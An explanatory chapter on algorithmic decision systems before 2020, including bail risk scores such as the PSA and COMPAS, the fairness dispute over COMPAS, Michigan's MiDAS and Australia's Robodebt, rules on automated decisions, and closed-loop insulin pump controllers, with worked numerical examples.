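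A face-matching system also has no representation of people correcting it. Its vectors describe faces, and it can't use them to predict or prevent a change to its threshold. The software had no way to influence Essex Police when the force stopped using live facial recognition in March 2026 over concerns about accuracy and bias, or when the force later revised its procedures and said it was confident that it could resume.

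## Risk scores in criminal justice

American courts use risk scores to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or get arrested again. Judges see the scores when setting bail and sometimes when sentencing, and the federal prison system uses one to help decide who can leave early. The pre-2020 rules on these scores include a state supreme court's list of required warnings and a state law that opens the calculations to the public.

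### The Public Safety Assessment, point by point

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is meant for the first decision after an arrest, which is whether to release the person until trial and on what conditions. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation made its point system public in *Public Safety Assessment* (2016). The foundation's researchers searched 1.5 million cases from about 300 jurisdictions for the facts that best predicted trouble before trial. They chose nine: the defendant's age and eight facts about current charges and criminal record. Race and sex aren't among them.

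Take an invented defendant, a 21-year-old man arrested for shoplifting. He has another charge pending and one earlier misdemeanor conviction, and he missed a court date last year. The PSA gives him three separate totals:

| Factor | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | not used | 2 | not used |
| Current charge isn't violent | not used | not used | 0 |
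| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Misdemeanor conviction, no felony | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No violent conviction | not used | 0 | 0 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | not used |
| None missed before that | 0 | not used | not used |
| Never sentenced to jail or prison | not used | 0 | not used |
| Total points | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Reported result | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No flag |

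The last row comes from conversion tables in *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a guide by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, which supports the tool's users. If the same man were 23, his new-arrest total would drop to 5 points and his score to 4. If police had arrested him for assault instead of shoplifting, he would have 4 points for violence, which is enough for a flag.

Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment Scoring Manual* (2022) allows staff to use only official records, not anything the defendant tells them. The same organisation's *PSA Requirements* (2022) forbids staff to calculate the scores by hand, because people make mistakes, but requires every report to list the results for all nine factors. A defence lawyer can therefore check the computer's calculation by hand.

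The scores are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction has its own policy for turning them into a recommendation. One county might recommend releasing a shoplifter on a promise to return, and another might recommend cash bail for the same person. The data can't settle which county is right, because that depends on how many unnecessary detentions a community will accept to prevent one arrest.

### COMPAS and its secret formula

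COMPAS is a commercial product from Equivant, formerly Northpointe. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its scores come from 137 questions that defendants answer or staff fill in from criminal records. The questions cover subjects including criminal history, substance use, family, employment, education and living situation (R Street Institute, 2023). In 2018 the company said that most of the questions assess what help a person needs, and that only six inputs feed the risk score. It keeps the exact calculation secret, so outsiders can't draw up a table like the one above for a COMPAS score.

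COMPAS produces a bar chart with a score from 1 to 10 for each kind of risk. It labels scores of 1 to 4 low, 5 to 7 medium and 8 to 10 high. The scores are relative to a reference group, so an 8 doesn't mean the defendant has an 80% chance of committing another crime.

### The warnings in Loomis

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors believed he had been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. COMPAS rated him high on all three of its scales. His pre-sentence report cautioned that the scores weren't intended to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited them, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation. The sentences totaled six years in prison and five under supervision.

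Loomis argued that he couldn't check the accuracy of a secret formula, that a score based on other people denied him an individual sentence, and that COMPAS shouldn't have taken his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) upheld the sentence but restricted the use of the scores. Judges may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or to set the length of a sentence, and must give independent reasons for the sentence they choose. Any pre-sentence report that contains a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

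1. the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors
2. the scores rest on group data, so they identify groups of high-risk offenders and not a particular high-risk person
3. some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk
4. COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin
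5. its developer designed it for the corrections department's decisions after sentencing, not for sentencing itself.

These warnings are accurate, but a judge can't use them to work out how far to discount a score of 9. The requirement for independent reasons is also easy to meet. Loomis's trial judge said afterwards that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and nobody can test that claim. Justice Shirley Abrahamson, concurring in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, wanted judges to set out "a meaningful process of reasoning" on the record whenever they consider a risk score, which would at least give an appeal court something to examine.

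### Rules on bail, prison and police data

The Idaho Code's *Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* requires everything a builder used to develop or validate a pretrial tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. If a court has considered a score, the defendant can review all the data and calculations behind it. EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) notes that the law also rules out trade secrecy as a defence. The law took effect in July 2019 and was the first of its kind in any state. A tool with a secret formula can't comply, whereas the PSA's developers had already published most of what a defendant would need. The law covers only pretrial tools, so it wouldn't have helped someone in Loomis's position.

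New Jersey built a risk score into its bail system. Its reform, in force since 1 January 2017, largely replaced cash bail with supervised release or, in the most serious cases, detention after a hearing. Court staff assess arrested defendants with the PSA, normally within 48 hours of their arrival in jail. Judges don't have to follow its recommendation on release, but must explain in writing if they depart from it. Wisconsin judges, by contrast, must show that they did not base their decision on the score.

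The federal First Step Act of December 2018 ordered the Attorney General to create a risk assessment for prisoners. The result, released in July 2019, was PATTERN, the Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs. It adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes, with separate scales for men and women, and sorts prisoners into minimum, low, medium and high risk. The Act requires the Justice Department to review, validate and publish the system every year.

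Eligible prisoners earn 10 days of credit towards earlier release for every 30 days of approved programmes. Those who stay at minimum or low risk for two assessments in a row earn 15. Someone who spends 360 days in programmes would earn 120 days, or 180 at the higher rate. Prisoners at medium or high risk also earn credits but normally need the warden's approval to use them, so a single point at the boundary between low and medium risk can delay release by months. This makes errors in PATTERN more serious than errors in a score that a judge merely reads. A 2021 review for the Justice Department found that PATTERN overpredicted reoffending by some groups, including Black women.

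In the EU, the 2016 directive on police data covers this field instead of Article 22 of the GDPR. Its Article 11 bans solely automated decisions that harm someone's legal position or significantly affect them, unless a law authorises the decision and gives the person at least the right to human intervention. Consent isn't an exception. The directive also bans profiling that leads to discrimination on the basis of sensitive data such as ethnic origin. As under the GDPR, a bail decision isn't solely automated if the judge really weighs the score. Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has also banned AI systems that predict, solely from profiling or personality traits, whether someone will commit a crime, even if a human makes the final decision.

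### The dispute over COMPAS and race

Two months before the Loomis ruling, the news organisation ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida. Its reporters matched defendants' scores with court records and counted who faced a new criminal charge within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* treats any score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, and its counts give these rates:

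| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Scored 5 or more | 59% | 35% |
| Of those who didn't reoffend, scored 5 or more | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, scored 4 or less | 28% | 48% |
| Of those who scored 5 or more, reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the error rates in the fourth and fifth rows. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be scored as higher risk, while white reoffenders were much more likely than Black reoffenders to be scored as low risk.

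Northpointe relied on the bottom row to argue that the score isn't biased against Black or white defendants, since a judge who sees a score of 5 or more should expect about the same chance of reoffending in either group. Statisticians call a score calibrated if each value corresponds to the same risk in every group. ProPublica replied that the score looks very different to the defendants, particularly those it wrongly marked as future criminals.

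Both sides had their numbers right, and the reason they could is arithmetic. Imagine a score with only two values. In both groups, 60% of the people with a high score reoffend and 30% of those with a low score do, so it is perfectly calibrated. The groups differ only in how many people get each score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 700 | 300 |
| ...of whom reoffend | 420 (60%) | 180 (60%) |
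| Low score | 300 | 700 |
| ...of whom reoffend | 90 (30%) | 210 (30%) |
| All who reoffend | 510 (51%) | 390 (39%) |
| False positive rate | 280 of 490 (57%) | 120 of 610 (20%) |
| False negative rate | 90 of 510 (18%) | 210 of 390 (54%) |

The overall rates of reoffending match those in Broward County, and the error rates are even further apart than the real ones. Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician, gave the general formula in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017). If p is a group's rate of reoffending, PPV is the share of high scorers who reoffend, and FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, then

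FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If 51% of group A and 39% of group B reoffend, a risk score with a PPV of 60% and a false negative rate of 35% in both groups would still have false positive rates of 45% for group A and 28% for group B. Equalizing both error rates would make the PPVs differ instead. With a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, the chance that someone with a high score reoffends would be 68% in group A and 56% in group B.

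Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for scores with any number of values in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). They considered three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in each group, and so do people who don't reoffend. A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

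The gap in error rates doesn't by itself show that Northpointe built the score badly, since any calibrated score would produce a similar gap from these base rates. This is a good defence of the formula but a weaker defence of using the score to detain people, because the score still wrongly flags people as high risk, and more of those people are Black. Lenders face the same kind of argument in disparate-impact cases.

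The data record charges rather than crimes, a problem neither theorem addresses. If police arrest Black people more readily for the same conduct, part of the difference between 51% and 39% reflects policing, and a score calibrated for new charges would overstate how many crimes Black defendants commit.

ProPublica's dataset was also flawed because it excluded people with less than two years of follow-up only if they hadn't reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that this raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the error lowers the share of high scorers who reoffend but barely changes the false positive and false negative rates, so the main finding still holds.

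The same records are relevant to Loomis's complaint about the use of sex in risk scores. Among defendants with high scores, 47.5% of women and 61.2% of men reoffended within two years. Northpointe offered a separate test for women, but Broward County didn't use it. The Wisconsin court had accepted the use of sex because it makes predictions more accurate, and in Broward County leaving it out overstated women's risk.

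### Two facts instead of 137 questions

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, then both at Dartmouth College, used the Broward data to test whether COMPAS's complexity made it more accurate. *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) reports that COMPAS predicted correctly about 65% of the time, while a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did so about 67% of the time. Dressel and Farid also paid ordinary people online to read a short description of each defendant and guess whether the person would reoffend. The majority guess of 20 people was right 67% of the time.

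The comparison with people is less reliable than the one with the formula. Participants learned after each guess whether they had been right, which judges don't, and a 2020 study by Zhiyuan Lin and colleagues found that algorithms did better than people who didn't get this feedback. The two-fact formula's accuracy doesn't depend on feedback. If it does as well as COMPAS, a court gains little accuracy by using a secret method that defendants can't examine.

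### What judges do with the scores

A risk score can change what happens to a defendant only if the judge considers it. Kentucky made risk assessment compulsory in bail decisions in 2011. Megan Stevenson, in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that the reform produced only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits.

The wording of the advice that accompanies a risk score seems to affect judges' decisions more than the score itself. Before June 2011, Kentucky judges already saw a defendant's predicted risk level. After that, they also saw a recommendation not to require money for the release of defendants at low or moderate risk. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright (2024) compared cases on either side of the date and of the risk cut-off. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by about 50%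 for borderline cases, though it gave judges no new information about defendants' risk.

Albright argues that a recommendation lets judges share the blame with whoever wrote the policy if a released defendant commits a violent crime. This explanation fits the evidence well, and it suggests that New Jersey's rule on written explanations also pushes judges towards the score, because following the score takes less work. In Kentucky, judges in areas with more Black defendants responded less to the recommendations, so the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores grew.

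The best evidence on the PSA comes from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where court commissioners decide on bail. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff gave the commissioner the PSA report only if the case number ended in an even digit (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*).

A May 2018 hearing illustrates how the report could tip a decision. A man with three pending misdemeanor cases had already missed a court date, and the prosecution wanted $300 in cash bail. Urban Milwaukee's *Algorithms Can Decide Pre-Trial Jail* quotes the commissioner, who called it "a close call" but followed the PSA and released him on a promise to return. According to PBS Wisconsin, he came back to court two months later with no new crimes on his record, but missed his sentencing that October.

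*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, January 2024) reported the final results. Commissioners moved modestly towards the recommendations. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, like the invented shoplifter, 45% were released on a promise when the commissioner saw the report and 58% when the commissioner didn't. But almost the same share of people were arrested again, 28% with the report and 27% without. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness didn't change significantly either.

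Griffin and colleagues suggest two reasons. The PSA didn't separate risky from safe defendants very well in Dane County, where people with high and low failure-to-appear scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself also seemed to have little effect. They estimate that only about 5% of arrested people would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post a small amount of cash. If so, even perfect predictions would have helped the commissioners improve few outcomes.

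*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed interim data from the trial and found that following the PSA's recommendations alone would have led to more mistakes than the human decisions, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have stayed out of trouble. A large language model also did worse than the humans.

In a second trial, in four Utah counties, judges who decided from paper files without a hearing were harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when judges could not see the PSA's recommendation, they required cash bail in 52.7% of all cases despite a recommendation for release. When they could see it, this fell to 46.1%, but they still overrode about 7 in 10 of the release recommendations they saw. Showing the report reduced disagreement with the PSA by about 6 percentage points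 both in Utah and in Dane County, where the PSA was harsher than the commissioners.

### A fixed sum and a human decision

In bail and sentencing, a person makes the decision, and the Utah judges regularly used that discretion. PATTERN's risk category comes closer to determining the outcome by itself, because the First Step Act attaches a consequence to it and a prisoner's only recourse is to appeal to the warden.

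As with credit scorecards, these tools' outputs are not selected for the effects they would have. The PSA estimates only what is likely to happen without bail, not what bail would achieve. Imai and colleagues propose scores that would also consider how each decision changes the outcome, and so distinguish between people whom bail would stop from reoffending and people who would reoffend regardless. A tool that recommended the option with the best expected results would look more like an agent, but Imai and colleagues haven't built one, and courts weren't using one before 2020.

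The PSA doesn't learn in use either. Its weak predictions in Dane County didn't change the points in its table, and only its developers can revise them. When they do, they have no outcome data for people who stayed in jail, just as lenders have none for applicants they refused.

Like a credit scorecard, the PSA cannot represent the fact that people may correct it, or influence whether they do. COMPAS is harder for outsiders to correct because its owner keeps the formula secret.

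## Scoring of benefit claimants, employees and job applicants

Some welfare agencies gave software much more authority than it has in American courts, where a judge who sees a risk score still makes the decision. In the 2010s, agencies in Michigan and Australia used computer systems to accuse people of fraud or bill them for debts, with little or no review by staff. Courts dealt with such systems mostly under general law, such as the right to due process. Canada, New York City and Illinois began to write rules specifically for automated decisions.

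### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, set out how it worked according to claimants who sued:

1. MiDAS compared claimants' own reports with employers' records. It spread a person's earnings for a quarter evenly over every week, even if the person had truthfully reported earning nothing in some of them.
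2. If the records didn't match, the system sent a multiple-choice questionnaire to the claimant's online account. One question asked whether the claimant had intentionally given false information, but nothing explained the reason for the suspicion.
3. If the claimant chose an incriminating answer, or didn't reply within ten days, MiDAS recorded a finding of intentional fraud.
4. The agency then demanded the benefits back, plus a penalty of four times that amount, which it could collect from wages and tax refunds.

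MiDAS checked claims from the previous six years, so some questionnaires went to accounts that people had stopped using.

Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and collected $300 a week in benefits for the other eight. Averaged over all 13 weeks, her earnings are $500 a week, which contradicts her correct report of no income for the weeks she was on benefits. If the agency treated all $2,400 of her benefits as fraudulent, she would owe $12,000, including the penalty.

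MiDAS made all the agency's fraud determinations between October 2013 and August 2015. Gilman (2026) reports in *Code and Consequences* that over 40,000 people were accused and more than a thousand declared bankruptcy. According to the *Cahoo* complaint, state auditors reviewed 22,427 of the automated findings and found no fraud in over 93% of them. Staff took some part in the determinations after August 2015, but the claimants alleged that staff used no more discretion than the software had. If so, the staff's role wouldn't have been meaningful human involvement in the European sense.

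Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. In July 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people accused of fraud could sue the state for damages (Bloomberg Law, *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings*, 2022). In January 2024 a court approved the resulting $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people (Carr, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, 2024). The state had already repaid money it wrongly took.

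### Robodebt and averaged income

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake by averaging annual income. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office had annual totals. If the two seemed to differ and the recipient didn't supply payslips or other evidence, the system divided the annual total by 26 and recalculated the benefit for each fortnight.

Take an invented benefit of A$500 a fortnight that falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. Three people each earn A$26,000 in a year and each collect the full A$500 for 13 fortnights:

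| | Earnings while on benefit | Earnings in the rest of the year | Real overpayment | Overpayment after averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked for half the year, then claimed | A$0 | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$5,850 |
| Earned the same all year and didn't report it | A$13,000 | A$13,000 | A$5,850 | A$5,850 |
| Worked only while claiming and didn't report it | A$26,000 | A$0 | A$6,500 | A$5,850 |

Averaging gives all three an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would entitle them to only A$50, so they appear to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of the 13 fortnights. This is right for the person with steady earnings. But the first person did nothing wrong and gets the same bill as the other two, because an annual total doesn't show when someone worked. An expert who wrote a report for the later royal commission points out in The Conversation that students are especially likely to have uneven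 earnings, since the academic year and the tax year don't coincide.

The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government recovered more than A$750 million of this from 381,000 people. The government puts the number of victims at over 500,000 in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

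In November 2019 the Federal Court declared that a debt based on averaging was unlawful, after the government conceded the case. An average could not prove that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. In 2020 the government cancelled the averaged debts and agreed to a settlement worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

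### Teachers' ratings in Houston

Houston's school district used a score to decide which teachers to dismiss. The software company SAS calculated it by comparing the growth in a teacher's students' test scores with the average across Texas, then dividing the difference by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. A score of 2 or more earned the top rating, and a score below −2 earned the bottom one.

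If a teacher's students fell 3 points short of average growth and the standard error was 1.4, the index would be −3 / 1.4 = −2.14, which earned the lowest rating. With a standard error of 3.5, the same shortfall would give −0.86, which counted as no detectable difference. A low rating therefore depended on how certain the estimate was as well as on the size of the shortfall.

Officials made the decisions, but they were under pressure to follow the scores. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective, and evaluated principals partly on progress towards that goal. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not check the results. The district also would not promptly correct a mistake in one teacher's score, because it would have had to pay to reanalyse every teacher, which could change other teachers' scores.

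In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas let the teachers' procedural due process claim go ahead. The judge relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests and couldn't get their urine samples tested independently because the samples had been destroyed. Houston's teachers were in the same position because they couldn't recalculate their scores.

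The judge rejected the teachers' other claims, including the claim that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The rational connection test is lenient and allows a government to use a "blunt" tool that achieves little. The ruling therefore protected teachers against errors in the calculation but not against a correctly calculated score that measured teaching badly. American credit reporting law has the same weakness.

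The parties settled in October 2017. According to the union's press release, reproduced in Ravitch (2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over value-added scores they couldn't independently test or challenge. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended such dismissals in practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet the court's standard.

### Home care in Arkansas and SyRI in the Netherlands

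Arkansas used an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people would get at home. Before 2016, nurses set the hours using their judgment. Under the new system, a nurse still asked the questions, but a formula sorted people into groups by their answers, and each group got a fixed number of hours. Some people's help fell from 56 hours a week to 32.

In *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order against using the formula on the people who had sued, because the department hadn't properly notified the public of the change when it adopted the rule. A lower court struck down the rule in 2018, and the state replaced the system the following year. The case helped the claimants, but the same argument would have failed against a department that gave proper notice of an equally bad formula.

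The Dutch government's System Risk Indication (SyRI) combined work, tax, benefits, housing, debt and other records, and used a secret risk model to select people for fraud investigations. A flag alone didn't stop anyone's benefits, because investigators still had to examine the case. SyRI counts as covered before 2020 because legislation authorised it in 2014. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that this legislation violated the right to private life, because nobody outside the government could adequately check how the system worked. The government did not appeal, and SyRI ended.

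### Canada's four impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019, with compliance required from April 2020. It covers federal systems that make or support decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests. Departments must complete and publish a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, which assigns each system to one of four levels. The requirements below come from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021), an early revision:

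| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely impact | Little or none, brief | Moderate, short-term | High, hard to reverse | Very high, irreversible |
| Final decision | Software may decide | Software may decide | A person | A person |
| Review | None | One outside expert or a published specification | Same as Level II | Two outside experts or a published specification |
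| Notice to the public | None | Plain-language notice | Notice and details of how the system works | Same as Level III |
| Explanation | General, for common results | With every refusal | With every refusal | With every refusal |
| Staff training | None | Documentation | Documentation and courses | Documentation, repeated courses and proof of completion |
| Backup plan | None | None | Required | Required |
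| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The directive applies even if an official makes the final decision, so it covers many systems that Article 22 of the GDPR doesn't. But the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes software that only automates calculations or applies straightforward criteria from a law. A Canadian version of Robodebt would probably still have been covered, because its income averaging replaced an official's judgment about when someone had earned their money, and no law prescribed that method.

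It is less clear whether a person would have had to approve each debt. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes the 2026 version of the questionnaire, in which 65 questions about risk are worth up to 169 points. A system with 90 points scores 53%, which puts it in Level III. Another 41 questions cover safeguards, such as consultation and privacy protection. If the department earns at least 80% of the safeguard points, it can deduct 15% from the risk score. The system would then have 76.5 points, or 45%, which puts it in Level II, where a person no longer has to make the final decision. This discount is too generous, because good privacy protection won't help a claimant whose income the software has miscalculated.

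Canada has strengthened the directive. The 2023 version added requirements to test models for bias and publish the results of expert reviews, and the government amended the directive again in June 2025. According to The Button Newsletter's *Responsible AI in the Canadian Public Sector*, systems that predate that amendment had until 24 June 2026 to comply. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) notes that Canada still has no general AI law, although a privacy bill introduced in June 2026 includes some duties on automated decisions.

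### New York's task force and Illinois's video interviews

New York City's Local Law 49 of 2018 only created a task force to recommend rules for city agencies' automated decision systems. An earlier draft would have made the agencies publish the systems' source code. Levy, Chasalow and Riley (2021) recount in *Algorithms and Decision-Making in the Public Sector* that the task force's members spent months failing to agree on what counted as an automated decision system, including whether an Excel spreadsheet could be one. The city was also reluctant to tell them which systems it used.

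The task force completed the work Local Law 49 had assigned it when it published its report in November 2019. The law imposed no requirements on any system, so it covered none. A 2021 law requires bias audits of some hiring software, and a 2022 city law requires agencies to report their algorithmic tools every year.

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, enacted in August 2019 and in force since January 2020, directly regulates programs that analyse recorded job interviews. Their input can include an applicant's words, voice and facial expressions, and they typically produce a score or ranking for a recruiter. Before using such a program, an employer must tell applicants about it, explain how it works and what general characteristics it evaluates, and get their consent. The employer must also delete the video within 30 days of an applicant's request.

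The law doesn't require the score to predict job performance, and it sets no penalties. It also doesn't guarantee another kind of interview to applicants who refuse consent, which makes the consent less meaningful. The Act remains in force in 2026. If employers rely solely on AI to choose candidates for in-person interviews, an amendment that took effect in 2022 requires them to report those candidates' race and ethnicity to the state. Since January 2026, a broader Illinois law has also banned AI that discriminates in employment decisions.

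### Automatic decisions without a goal

MiDAS acted without a person making the decision, and Robodebt largely did too. The Arkansas formula was nearly as automated, since the nurse collected the answers but couldn't adjust the hours of care. Officials or recruiters normally made the final decision with the other systems, although officials in Houston had strong reasons to follow the score.

None of these systems chose its outputs based on the effects they would have. MiDAS applied fixed sequences of tests, which the court called "logic trees" in a later *Cahoo* opinion. It would have accused the same people even if the agency had never collected any money. According to the complaint, the agency's contingency fund grew by about $152 million between late 2012 and October 2016. Any aim to raise revenue was the state's, because the software didn't select claimants in order to increase the fund.

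MiDAS and Robodebt didn't learn from the effects of their decisions. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the averaging formula would produce the same error for the next person with uneven earnings. Houston's teacher scores changed when new test results arrived, but the model didn't learn from what happened to teachers after it rated them.

These systems also could not represent or influence their own correction. Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, according to *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, but continued for almost three more years. The software did nothing to keep itself running, and the government could have stopped using averages at any time. Debts based solely on averages ended when the government stopped using them in November 2019.

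## Insulin pumps and automated vehicles

Pre-2020 rules covered both automated insulin pumps and automated vehicles. These systems work toward a target, unlike a credit score or a benefits formula. An automated pump measures the patient's glucose, adjusts the dose, and measures again five minutes later. The more advanced vehicles compare several possible paths before taking one. The vehicle rules dealt largely with how a person could take over driving.

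### Sensor, controller and pump

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lets glucose move from the blood into the body's cells. An overdose can quickly lead to a coma or death, while years of too little insulin damage the eyes, kidneys and nerves. An automated system has three parts that work in a loop:

1. A sensor under the skin estimates glucose, typically every five minutes.
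2. A controller calculates how much insulin to give.
3. A pump delivers the insulin, which affects later readings.

*Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas* (Bequette, Cameron and colleagues, 2016) explains why this is harder than heating a room. The sensor lags behind the blood by 5 to 10 minutes, and filtering the signal can double that delay. Even rapid-acting insulin takes about 75 minutes to reach its peak effect. A pump can't take back insulin it has delivered, so a controller that kept adding insulin until the reading fell would give far too much.

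The reading can also be wrong. If a sleeping patient rolls onto the sensor, the pressure makes the reading drop and the controller may cut the insulin. When the patient rolls off, the reading climbs steeply, which can look like a meal and lead to an overdose.

### A dose from the MiniMed 670G

The FDA approved Medtronic's MiniMed 670G in September 2016, initially for people aged 14 and over. Its controller uses proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control with insulin feedback, according to *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*. *A Wearable, Dual Closed‐loop Insulin Delivery System for Precision Diabetes Management* gives the standard PID formula for insulin. With a simple feedback term added, it becomes:

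u = K₁(G − T) + K₂∫(G − T)dt + K₃(dG/dt) − γI

The result, u, is the rate of insulin delivery. G is the glucose reading, T is the target, and I is the estimated amount of insulin already in the blood. The constants K₁, K₂, K₃ and γ weight the terms.

The proportional term responds to the current gap between the glucose reading and the target. The integral term adds up past gaps, so a reading that stays slightly high gradually raises the dose. The derivative term responds to how fast glucose is rising or falling. Engineers added insulin feedback because PID control alone tended to cause low glucose some time after meals, when earlier doses were still taking effect.

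The 670G's standard target is 120 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). Suppose a patient who normally needs 1 unit of insulin an hour has a reading of 180, rising by 2 mg/dL a minute. With invented constants, the calculation looks like this:

| Term | Calculation | Units per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 60 mg/dL above target | 0.01 × 60 | 0.6 |
| Integral: built up from past gaps | | 1.5 |
| Derivative: rising 2 mg/dL a minute | 0.3 × 2 | 0.6 |
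| Insulin feedback: blood insulin matches a steady 1.8 units an hour | −0.5 × 1.8 | −0.9 |
| Delivery rate | | 1.8 |

The pump would deliver 1.8/12 = 0.15 units over the next five minutes. If blood insulin had been at its normal level, the feedback term would have been −0.5 and the rate 2.2 units an hour.

In automatic mode, the 670G adjusts only basal insulin, the steady background supply. FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2018) explains that patients must still estimate the carbohydrates in each meal and give themselves a matching dose. If glucose is above 150 mg/dL, the pump may recommend a correction dose, but the patient decides whether to take it.

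The summary also tells patients to confirm the sensor's reading with a finger-prick test before changing their own doses. Yet the pump adjusts basal insulin from the same sensor every five minutes. This makes sense because the pump's adjustments are much smaller. A large meal can require 15 units at once, a hundred times the dose in the example. The controller can also partly make up for a small error at the next reading.

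If the 670G receives no readings for more than five minutes, or detects that it has been giving too much or too little insulin, it switches to a fixed rate. If the problem lasts 90 minutes, the pump leaves automatic mode. The patient can suspend insulin delivery at any time.

### Control-IQ acts on a forecast

Control-IQ, which the FDA authorised on 13 December 2019, runs on an insulin pump from Tandem Diabetes Care and uses a form of model predictive control. Such a controller generally uses a model of the body to forecast glucose and calculates the insulin rate that keeps the forecast closest to the target (Viroonluecha, Egea-Lopez and Santa, 2022, *Evaluation of blood glucose level control in type 1 diabetic patients*).

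Breton and Kovatchev (2021), in *One Year Real-World Use of the Control-IQ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop Technology*, describe Control-IQ's version. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead from sensor readings and the insulin already delivered, then acts according to these thresholds:

| Predicted glucose (mg/dL) | Action |
|---|---|
| Below 70 | Stop basal insulin |
| 70 to 112.5 | Reduce basal insulin |
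| 112.5 to 160 | Keep the patient's programmed rate |
| 160 to 180 | Increase basal insulin |
| Above 180 | Give a correction dose, at most once an hour |

For the correction dose, Control-IQ calculates how much insulin would bring glucose down to 110 mg/dL and delivers 60% of it, which leaves some room for error in the forecast. If the forecast is 210 mg/dL and one unit lowers the patient's glucose by 50 mg/dL, the full correction is (210 − 110)/50 = 2 units, and the pump delivers 1.2.

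Suppose another patient has a reading of 170 after exercise, and the forecast is 105. Control-IQ reduces the insulin even though glucose is still well above 110. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes* calls PID control purely reactive by comparison. That is a little unfair, because the derivative term would also lower the dose when glucose was falling. But a forecast can account for the delays in measuring glucose and absorbing insulin. Bequette and colleagues cite a head-to-head clinical trial in which predictive control performed better.

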